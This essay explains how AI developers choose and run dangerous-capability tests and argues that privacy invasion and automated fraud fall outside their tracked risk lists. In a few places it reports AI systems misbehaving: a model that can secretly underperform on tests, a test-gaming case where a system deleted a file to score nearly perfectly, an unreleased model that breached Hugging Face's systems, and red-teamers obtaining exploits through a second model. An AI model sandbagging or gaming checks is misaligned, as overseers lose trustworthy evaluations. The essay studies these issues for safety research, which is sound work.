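# Hazardous AI skills that dangerous-capability tests leave out

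## Dangerous-capability tests and threat models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that enables serious harm, whether or not the model would normally agree to do it. The large AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. A developer chooses its tests based on its safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The risk areas that a framework names and tests for are its listed domains. These usually include biological weapons, cyberattack and some forms of autonomous action by the model, though each company draws up its own list. An off-list skill is a hazardous ability that falls outside every listed domain,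 such as working out a stranger's home address from scattered public posts.

The practice is new. When Phuong (2024) described Google DeepMind's testing program in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, the company was tracking seven kinds of threat. Phuong called the link between the tests and the threats very rough. Biology is an example of how developers now make that link.

### One test from start to finish

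In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) propose that testers first settle which decision the test will inform, such as whether to release the model. The testers then write a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. From the threat model, they pick the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker and set the level at which each one becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on that level while the test is still being designed, because a dispute over it is far more damaging once the results are in.

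Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threshold called CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help novices to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Novices here are people or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

Evaluators next identify the step where a novice gets stuck. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, calls this step a bottleneck and gives hands-on laboratory skill as an example. If experts believe that novices fail because they cannot carry out laboratory procedures, evaluators test whether a model can get novices through them. Testing only the bottleneck saves a great deal of work, since a model that leaves it in place adds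 little by helping with the easier steps. But this approach depends on the experts having found the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model may fail the chosen test and still help an attacker in a way nobody examined.

Testers cannot ask a novice to build a real weapon, so they have to use a safer task to represent the hard step. Anthropic's tests included two long written virology tasks and a set of virology questions with images. Anthropic set the threshold for a notable score at 0.80 on the long tasks and at 0.221, the human expert average, on the questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the questions.

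Experts also worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, while one chemist gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. Its safeguards therefore include automatic classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may have an exemption, payments to people who report ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

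OpenAI similarly activated its biology safeguards for GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Higher capability levels require stricter measures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack, at which OpenAI requires safeguards even for use by its own staff.

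The weakest link in this chain is between the test task and the real step, and two studies of novices show how much results on the two can differ. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and set them tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of the group with AI models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, against 6.6% of the group with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled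 all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold benefit, with a range (0.74 to 2.62) that includes no benefit.

Both studies used models from 2025, so neither gives a figure for what a novice could do with a current one. They do show that good results on written problems can come well before good results in laboratory work. In one respect, though, the laboratory trial overstates what a real attacker could do, because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find.

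### Ability, refusal and safeguards

The virology scores are evidence about what the model can do. Testers need different methods, and often a different version of the model, to find out whether it will do it when a user asks and whether its safeguards hold against a user determined to get past them.

Testers try to keep refusals from affecting their measurements of a model's ability. Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, from which it had removed the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Refusals can otherwise badly distort the scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models for developers, found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets, and it corrects for refusals before comparing models.

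Testers measure refusal by sending harmful requests to a model with its training left in place. The results depend on how the model is accessed. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests when software called the model directly, and to 99.53% in its own chat product, where every conversation includes safety instructions. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by adding outside filters to the model's own refusals.

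Fable and Mythos show why the third question is separate from the others. They are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest release. If a biologist with approved access can get something from Mythos that an ordinary user cannot get from Fable, the difference comes from the safeguards. Anthropic hired outside attackers to test the safeguards on Fable 5.1. One firm, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to obtain working software exploits. It got none from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by also using a second, weaker model.

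In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring their knowledge, their resistance to persistent attempts to draw out harmful answers, and how usable those answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. When more resistant models gave in, their answers were no less usable. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, while resistance followed no common trend. The AI judge used in the study scored some 18 to 24 points higher than human experts on a 100-point scale, so the figures are good for ranking models but poor for judging absolute risk.

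### Elicitation, and what a low score means

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, can change a test result as much as the choice of model does. Phuong reported that a few weeks of elicitation raised Google DeepMind's test scores by roughly 30%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report AI abilities, cites work by METR, which tests how well models act on their own. In that work, elicitation made a much larger difference than the choice of model version on certain tasks.

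A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also mean that the model refused, that the testers wrote poor prompts, or that they withheld a tool, such as internet access, that a real user would have. Users also keep finding better methods after a release, and the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to leave a margin for abilities that come within reach some months after launch.

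One argument for limiting testing effort is that an attacker may be no better at using a model than anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. This is sensible when a threat model names the attacker, but without a threat model testers don't know whose abilities to match.

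A model could also hold back deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when testers pushed it to do so. Anthropic saw no such behavior when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company. Still, the possibility limits what any test of behavior can prove. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that such tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, but give an upper bound only if the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

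High scores can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test in which an AI system had to produce output identical to a file's contents. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and earned a nearly perfect score.

### Why one skill is a poor guide to another

Good testing is expensive, so developers would like to infer dangerous skills from general ability, and they routinely do this for weaker models. If a new model scores lower on broad benchmarks than an older model the developer has already judged safe, the developer treats the new one as safe too. This inference works as long as skills rise together. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can look alike on general tests while one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

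Recent models' skills are often uneven in this way. Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor on most of Anthropic's general tests, but the biologists who had tried both rated the new model's help as equal or lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High risk in biology and cybersecurity, but none reaches that level in AI self-improvement. OpenAI fitted the safeguards to each model's capability profile, meaning its levels across many separate skills rather than one overall score. Skills can be uneven even within a single piece of work. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the models gave novices usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers on tasks that required analyzing genetic sequences.

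The common name for this pattern, the "jagged frontier", comes from a 2023 study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks within its abilities. On a task that looked about as hard but was beyond its abilities, they were less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

### A listed skill beside an off-list one

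For biological weapons, Anthropic's system card describes a written threat model, expert panels, tests on a version of the model without safeguards, thresholds for notable scores, and dedicated classifiers. It covers tracking and surveillance of people only as a type of request the model should handle properly. Simulated users try to steer the model toward harmful help over a long conversation, and graders record how often it behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than Mythos 5 when neither had the chat product's safety instructions.

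That test measures refusal. The card has no score for how well the model could track somebody if it agreed to, no comparison with a skilled investigator, and no skill level that would trigger stronger safeguards. If the next model were twice as good at finding people and refused just as often, the test would give the same result.

Tests can leave out a hazardous skill even within a listed domain. Gekker and colleagues illustrate their method with a scenario in which a software developer launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure from the inside. They leave out reconnaissance, the collection of public information about a target before approaching it, because an insider already knows the target. That is right for this scenario, but the skill would matter a great deal to a stranger planning a fraud, and tests built for the insider scenario would not show whether a model has it. Gekker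 and colleagues accept that testers usually cannot define every threat model in advance, and recommend refining the set as testing goes on.

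## Choosing which domains to test

Anthropic measures a model's skill with biological weapons but not its skill at tracking people, because tracking people is not on its list of domains. Developers draw up such lists in four steps. They name an outcome bad enough to call for special precautions, trace how an AI model could help cause it, check that path against their rules for what belongs on the list, and set the level of ability at which the precautions become mandatory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all four steps and explains why the company left some areas out.

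### From a severe outcome to a threshold

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It handles many smaller harms through its other safety work, and says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of its three listed domains, which it calls Tracked Categories. In biology, one outcome it considers is a terrorist attack with a known agent, made possible by novices who could not make such a weapon by themselves. The High threshold is therefore the point where a model gives these novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. The Critical threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model helping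 an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the full production of a threat without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
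| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

If OpenAI compared each new model with the tools now on the market, including its competitors' models, rather than with a fixed 2021 baseline, each release would add only a little and perhaps none would ever count as dangerous. OpenAI does take competitors into account when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that domain. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

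Adding a domain to the list commits OpenAI to a good deal of work. Before release, it runs automated tests in each Tracked Category on every model within the framework's scope. If the results leave doubt, it can add expert red teaming, outside evaluations or laboratory studies. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. This work gives a developer a practical reason to keep its list short.

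Reaching a capability threshold can change how a company trains and monitors its models, but progress in a skill that isn't on the list of tested domains would not trigger such changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response to these events of August 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

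OpenAI said at the time that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already in progress. The changes OpenAI announced concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it mentioned no change to its rules for choosing domains. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, and the list of domains was the same in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both new models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated only Astra High in self-improvement.

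### OpenAI's five inclusion rules

A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the area contains a plausible threat model that ends in harm on the scale defined above.
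- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it after the event.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of these rules. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

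Only one of the five rules, severity, concerns the size of the harm, so the other four can exclude a capability however much damage it might do. For example, a hazard that nobody at OpenAI or among its advisers has imagined cannot pass the plausibility rule, because there is no path to harm to examine.

The net new rule is hard to apply. Read strictly, it excludes anything criminals already do. But its wording allows an old harm to count if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a new kind of attacker, so a generous reading would include almost any crime that becomes cheaper. OpenAI gives no figure for how much cheaper or larger an old harm has to become. A harm with many recorded victims is easy to document, but those records also suggest that people could cause it without advanced AI. OpenAI notes that some net new risks may call for significant safeguards before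 the harm has ever happened. The case for listing those risks has to rest on tests and argument, because there are no incidents to count.

The rule on timing favors sudden catastrophes over slow damage. An engineered epidemic easily meets it, but a harm that builds up over years and that a government could still correct would fail, even if the total damage were very large. OpenAI also does not say whether many small losses to different people can add up to the hundreds of billions of dollars in its definition of severe harm. This matters a great deal for fraud and the exposure of private facts, where each victim's loss is usually small by comparison.

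### Capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not track

OpenAI has five Research Categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five rules. Three concern a model's own conduct: underperforming on tests, undermining its safeguards, and surviving and spreading without human help. The other two are long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

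OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these areas, improve its measurement methods and publish summaries of its findings where it can. It also names a possible response for each area. If a model may be holding back on tests, for instance, OpenAI can find a way to bring out its full ability or use a cautious upper estimate instead of the score. If a model could replicate and adapt by itself, OpenAI would move that capability to the Tracked list.

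Nuclear weapons show how a very severe risk can end up in this group. They were part of a Tracked Category until April 2025. OpenAI explains that the expertise needed to build one is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The main obstacles to tracking the risk therefore appear to be the difficulty of measuring it and the doubtful path from a chatbot's advice to a working bomb. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons and tests whether they do.

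When OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category in April 2025, it kept only AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category. The company argues that a rapid acceleration of AI research would be plausible, net new and perhaps irreversible, though it concedes that the severely harmful consequences would be hard to predict. OpenAI can therefore track a capability whose path to severe harm is quite indirect, if it thinks the danger could get out of control.

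This scheme includes deceiving people only as part of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's definition of that term includes successful social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) when a model needs it to complete a larger attack. This covers a model that deceives someone during its own long operation, but not a person who uses a model to write deceptive messages.

### The removal of persuasion

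Until April 2025 OpenAI also tracked persuasion, the risk that a model would help manipulate people, for example through propaganda or election interference. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level when the company stopped testing for persuasion. Under the rules then in force, OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above medium (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

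In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion risks do not fit its criteria for inclusion. The company believes that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and it points to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

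OpenAI did not say which of the five rules persuasion fails. An AI safety researcher from outside the company, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, suggested two possible reasons, that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and that it is a vaguer and more ambivalent danger than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

The measurement argument has some force. OpenAI evidently had a way to rate persuasion, since it gave its models a level. But its rule requires evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a test of how far a chatbot shifts opinions in a short conversation may be a poor guide to whether it could swing an election. Persuasion can also do good, but that is a weaker reason for not tracking it. Goldman and Kahn mention research by Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Skills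 in biology and cybersecurity can do good too, and OpenAI tracks both while stressing their benefits.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, objected on different grounds. She told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. She was in effect disputing OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Harm to particular groups can be grave without reaching thousands of deaths, so a company that accepts the definition can agree with Radsch about the danger to these groups and still leave persuasion off the list.

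Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organization that helps people detect manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

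The medium rating supports Bogen's concern about timing, though it does not reveal OpenAI's motives. The new framework also permits the release of High models with adequate safeguards, so keeping persuasion on the list would no longer have barred OpenAI from releasing a model at that level. OpenAI would have had to keep measuring the ability and, once a model reached High, show that its safeguards were sufficient. It now relies mainly on its usage rules and on detecting abuse after release, neither of which measures how much more persuasive a new model is than the last one. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe saw the change as a possible move from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for society, regulators or ordinary usage rules, and said its political effects remained to be seen.

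### Four risks in the EU Code of Practice

European rules have since put manipulation back on the list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Under the Code, they must always identify four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The Code also has a clause on open-ended testing. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

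In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The new document covers all four risks and sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The financial bar is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. But because the harm must come from a single incident, many small and separate losses can't be added together to reach the bar, a question the older definition leaves open.

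The lower bar has not led OpenAI to set lower capability thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, its middle and top tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and its cyber tiers are very close to the framework's. A model that could help cause an incident with 60 deaths would count as a risk under the legal document, but OpenAI has no separate, earlier warning level for such a model.

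OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including through influence operations and election interference. Manipulation is on OpenAI's legal list of risks, but the company sets no tiers for it, so it has no threshold for judging when a model has become too good at manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than evaluations before release. For the other three risks on the list, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

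### How other developers' lists differ

Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation among its domains, and it added new capability levels to its framework in April 2026. Two leading developers have therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether manipulation belongs in their own frameworks. The disagreement more likely comes from different views of what counts as severe and what a test can measure than from differences between their models, since both companies make general-purpose chatbots with similar abilities.

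Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds. One of them, CB-1, covers helping novices with chemical and biological weapons. Because a threshold like this specifies an attacker, a kind of help and an outcome, the policy covers a narrower set of dangers than a domain name such as "biology" might suggest.

Meta starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and asks whether a model could make them possible. It counts large-scale fraud and scams as a cyber outcome, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern software vulnerabilities and attacks on defended systems. Two companies can therefore both list "cyber" but mean different skills, which a reader who compares only the names of their domains would miss.

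### The SaferAI study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Nine of the twelve companies track between two and four domains. Few of them justify leaving out other domains, so OpenAI's published reason for dropping persuasion is unusual, though incomplete.

Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding new domains of risk. A developer can apply its inclusion rules carefully and still miss a hazard, because the rules apply only to hazards that somebody has already proposed.

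SaferAI scored documents, so its results do not show what the companies do in practice. A company may search for new risks without describing the search, or describe one it rarely carries out. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks, which gives it a stake in the comparison. These limits matter more for the exact percentages and the ranking of companies than for the finding on new domains, where all twelve scored poorly.

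In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI set up a process for identifying unknown risks. In the 2025 version, it says that it reviews the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns significant new information. It draws on its own research and internal signals and, where appropriate, on feedback from outside experts. OpenAI would have to learn of a new hazard in one of those ways before it could apply its five rules to it.

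## Applying the selection rules to privacy invasion and fraud

OpenAI's five selection rules can explain why its list leaves out privacy invasion and fraud, which are too familiar for a weak search for new risks to have missed. The framework gives reasons for leaving out persuasion and nuclear weapons, but it does not apply the rules to attribute inference or automated personalized fraud, neither of which passes all five. Attribute inference means working out personal facts, such as a home town or income, from text that does not state them. In automated personalized fraud, a model researches each victim, writes to them and keeps the conversation going with little human work.

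| Rule | Attribute inference | Automated personalized fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes weakly, because the path to mass harm needs a persecutor | Passes if losses to separate victims count together |
| Measurable | Accuracy is easy to score but a poor guide to severe harm | Testers can count clicks and replies but not real losses |
| Severe | Fails | Probably fails, depending on how much fraud AI adds |
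| Net new | Passes on a generous reading | Passes only on a generous reading |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes for the person exposed, but not clearly for society | Fails |

### Plausible and measurable

Attribute inference could lead most directly to severe harm if a government or armed group used it to find the members of a minority. A model could help identify people who have never stated their religion or politics. But most of the harm depends on someone who already has the will and the means to hurt thousands of people.

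One operator with a capable model could run a great many frauds at once. Each victim would lose far less than OpenAI's threshold, so these frauds would count as severe harm only if the threshold applies to the victims' combined losses.

Evaluators can test attribute inference by giving a model text written by people whose details they know and counting its correct guesses. But an accurate score is not enough to satisfy OpenAI's rule, because evaluators could not tell from better guesses about home towns how much likelier a mass persecution had become.

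A model's skill at fraud is hard to test, partly for ethical reasons. Researchers can count how many people click on a harmless test message, but they can't take people's savings to find out how much a model could steal. A click is also only the first step in the costliest frauds, which can last for weeks or months.

### Severe

The newest official US figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and $20.877 billion in losses, up 26% from 2024. Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of the losses. Three crimes in which the offender usually has to win a particular person's trust account for $12.6 billion: investment fraud, romance scams, and business email compromise, where the offender typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

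OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that means at least $200 billion, the FBI's total for all complaints is about a tenth of it. Complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million. The real figure is probably higher, because the FBI believes many victims do not realize AI was involved, but it would have to be more than 200 times higher to reach the threshold.

Most victims never complain to the authorities, so surveys give much larger totals. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that American adults lost $68 billion in 2025, more than four times what people reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A JPMorganChase executive, writing in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), cites an FTC estimate of as much as $158 billion a year, which is still below $200 billion.

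The same report's worldwide estimate is above it. The alliance, a nonprofit that brings together governments, banks and technology companies, surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets through an online panel, and 23% said they had lost money to scams. It estimated that scams cost people $442 billion worldwide in twelve months.

The alliance has since adopted a stricter method, which it explains in *Measuring What Matters*. Respondents first say whether they encountered a scam, then whether they interacted with the scammer, and then whether they lost money. Those who lost money choose a range for the loss and then give an exact amount, and people with large losses get a chance to correct their answers. The alliance discards contradictory answers, as well as losses larger than the household's yearly income unless the respondent can account for them. To get a national total, it multiplies the average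 loss by the estimated number of victims.

In France, for example, 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money, which implies about 2.9 million victims. The average loss was €1,573. Multiplying the two gives about €4.56 billion, though the alliance reports €4.65 billion. Such a national total depends heavily on a small number of respondents, so a few very large losses can change it a good deal.

The new method made a large difference. According to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026), estimated scam losses in New Zealand fell to about a sixth of the previous year's, although the share of adults who had encountered a scam rose slightly, from 82% to 83%. The new loss estimate is based on 90 survey answers. Worldwide, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026) found that 9% of adults had lost money, down from 23% the year before. Most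 of that drop probably comes from the new questions.

Dividing the worldwide total by six as well would be a mistake. The alliance's 2026 estimate for 13 Asian markets alone is $136.5 billion, so the world total may still be above $200 billion. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press investigation, mentions estimates above $500 billion a year.

OpenAI's rule concerns the harm that a frontier model would create, so a very large total for all fraud doesn't show that fraud meets it. If the $442 billion figure is right, AI would have to increase the world's fraud losses by about 45% to add $200 billion a year, and nothing in the recorded losses comes near that. But the rule requires only a plausible threat model, so past losses can't exclude such an increase, and someone who expects models to automate most of a fraudster's work could argue for one. On present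 evidence fraud probably fails the severity rule, but this is a judgment about the future, and reasonable people could differ.

OpenAI's legal framework has a lower threshold of $1 billion in losses, but they must come from a single incident. At the average loss of $20,699 per complaint reported by the FBI, an incident of that size would need about 48,000 victims. The definition doesn't specify whether one coordinated campaign against that many people would be a single incident.

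No comparable total exists for attribute inference. The nearest categories in the FBI's data are harassment and stalking, with 21,557 complaints and $27.7 million in losses, and identity theft, with $185.8 million in losses. Both losses are thousands of times too small, and most of the cases probably involved no inference by a model. Financial loss is also a poor measure of this harm, since someone whose stalker finds out where they live may lose no money.

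### Net new, and instantaneous or irremediable

Online crime was already a large problem in 2021, the baseline year for the net new rule, when the FBI recorded $6.9 billion in losses. Reported losses have since tripled, but complaints that mention AI account for only about 6% of the increase. More than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which is at least as plausible a cause of the increase as AI.

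Personalized fraud on a large scale does not need AI either. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. Automated fraud therefore fails a strict reading of the net new rule, but it passes a generous one, because a model that let one person do the work of a scam compound would make the crime possible for a new kind of criminal.

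Attribute inference fits the selection rules better. In 2021, a patient investigator could read a person's posts and make good guesses about their life, but nobody could cheaply do this for millions of people whose posts had little in common.

The timing rule is the clearest obstacle for fraud, because banks, police and legislators can respond while losses are still building up over thousands of separate crimes. In the alliance's 2025 survey, 74% of victims reported the scam to their payment service and 30% recovered at least part of the money. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency scams with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

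A private fact cannot become private again once a stranger has it. Attribute inference therefore fits the rule on irreversible harm better than the others, but that rule covers only severe harm, and the harm to one exposed person is not severe by OpenAI's definition.

Attribute inference therefore fails the severity rule and is hard to measure, while fraud fails the timing rule and probably the severity rule. The rules are enough to explain why both skills are missing from the list, so the omission need not be an oversight. They don't show that OpenAI considered either skill, because the list would look the same if it hadn't.

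Privacy invasion and fraud do not easily qualify for OpenAI's Research Categories, because these too must have the potential to contribute to severe harm. A skill that causes great total damage through many small harms can therefore be left out of both the Tracked and Research Categories.

### The case for a short list

Every Tracked Category takes a lot of work to maintain. OpenAI writes a threat model for it, prepares a version of the model that rarely refuses, looks for the best tools to use with that version, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. An unclear result may require a study as large as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which still left wide uncertainty. OpenAI also says it now releases models more often. If it added ten domains without adding staff, it would test biological weapons less well.

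The strongest argument for testing other dangers before fraud is that developers can correct their mistakes about fraud. If a developer underestimates how much its model helps fraudsters, people will be harmed, but complaints will rise, banks will notice, and the company can tighten its safeguards in the next release. If it makes the same mistake about an engineered epidemic, it may have no chance to correct it. A company with limited resources has good reason to use them first on risks where it cannot learn by trial and error.

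A threshold is also useful only if somebody can act on it. When a model reaches a biology threshold, the developer can block a fairly narrow set of topics without most users noticing. Fraud relies on writing friendly messages, remembering what a person said and answering their doubts, which salespeople, teachers and charities also do. Attribute inference is close to ordinary careful reading. A developer could not remove these abilities without damaging the product, so a "High" rating might soon apply to every capable model and change nothing.

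Other institutions also deal with these harms. Fraud is a crime nearly everywhere, and many countries have laws on stalking and the use of personal data. Banks can stop a suspicious payment whether or not AI wrote the message that led to it. OpenAI can investigate misuse and ban users who break its rules. With biological weapons, the police and the courts would mostly act after the damage was done, so a developer's own safeguards matter more.

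### Replies to the case

The argument about mistakes assumes that they are corrected quickly, but for fraud they often are not. In the alliance's 2026 survey, only 3% of adults had reported a scam to the authorities, and the FBI says many victims do not know that AI was involved. If AI caused a rise in fraud, the rise could continue for years before anyone could distinguish it from the effects of cryptocurrency's growth or a change in survey questions.

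Many small harms can add up to a large one. If AI raised worldwide fraud by a tenth, the extra losses would be about $44 billion a year, based on the $442 billion estimate. They would pass $200 billion within five years without any single catastrophe, or in about ten years if the true total is half as large. A defender of the short list can fairly answer that almost any useful technology causes this much damage over enough years, so a rule that counted cumulative harm would need a new limit. That is a reason to set one, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm currently lacks.

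Financial losses also understate the harm to some victims. In 2025, the FBI received 11,316 complaints of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) from people under 20. Their reported losses totaled $1.3 million, or about $115 per complaint. The FBI says shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help. Most of these cases would barely count under a definition of severity based only on dollars, deaths and grave injuries.

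Usage policies don't measure a model's skill at fraud or persuasion. OpenAI would have to infer a new model's skill at deception from the number of abuse cases, which depends on how many criminals use its product and how many of them it catches. Criminal law doesn't measure skill either, and much of it can't be enforced when the offenders work from another continent.

The measurability rule can also become circular, since nobody learns to measure a skill well while developers leave it untracked for lack of a good measure. OpenAI's rule partly avoids this by requiring only that evaluators can construct a suitable test, not that one already exists, but somebody has to try to construct one to find out. OpenAI promises to do this work for its five Research Categories, which include neither fraud nor attribute inference.

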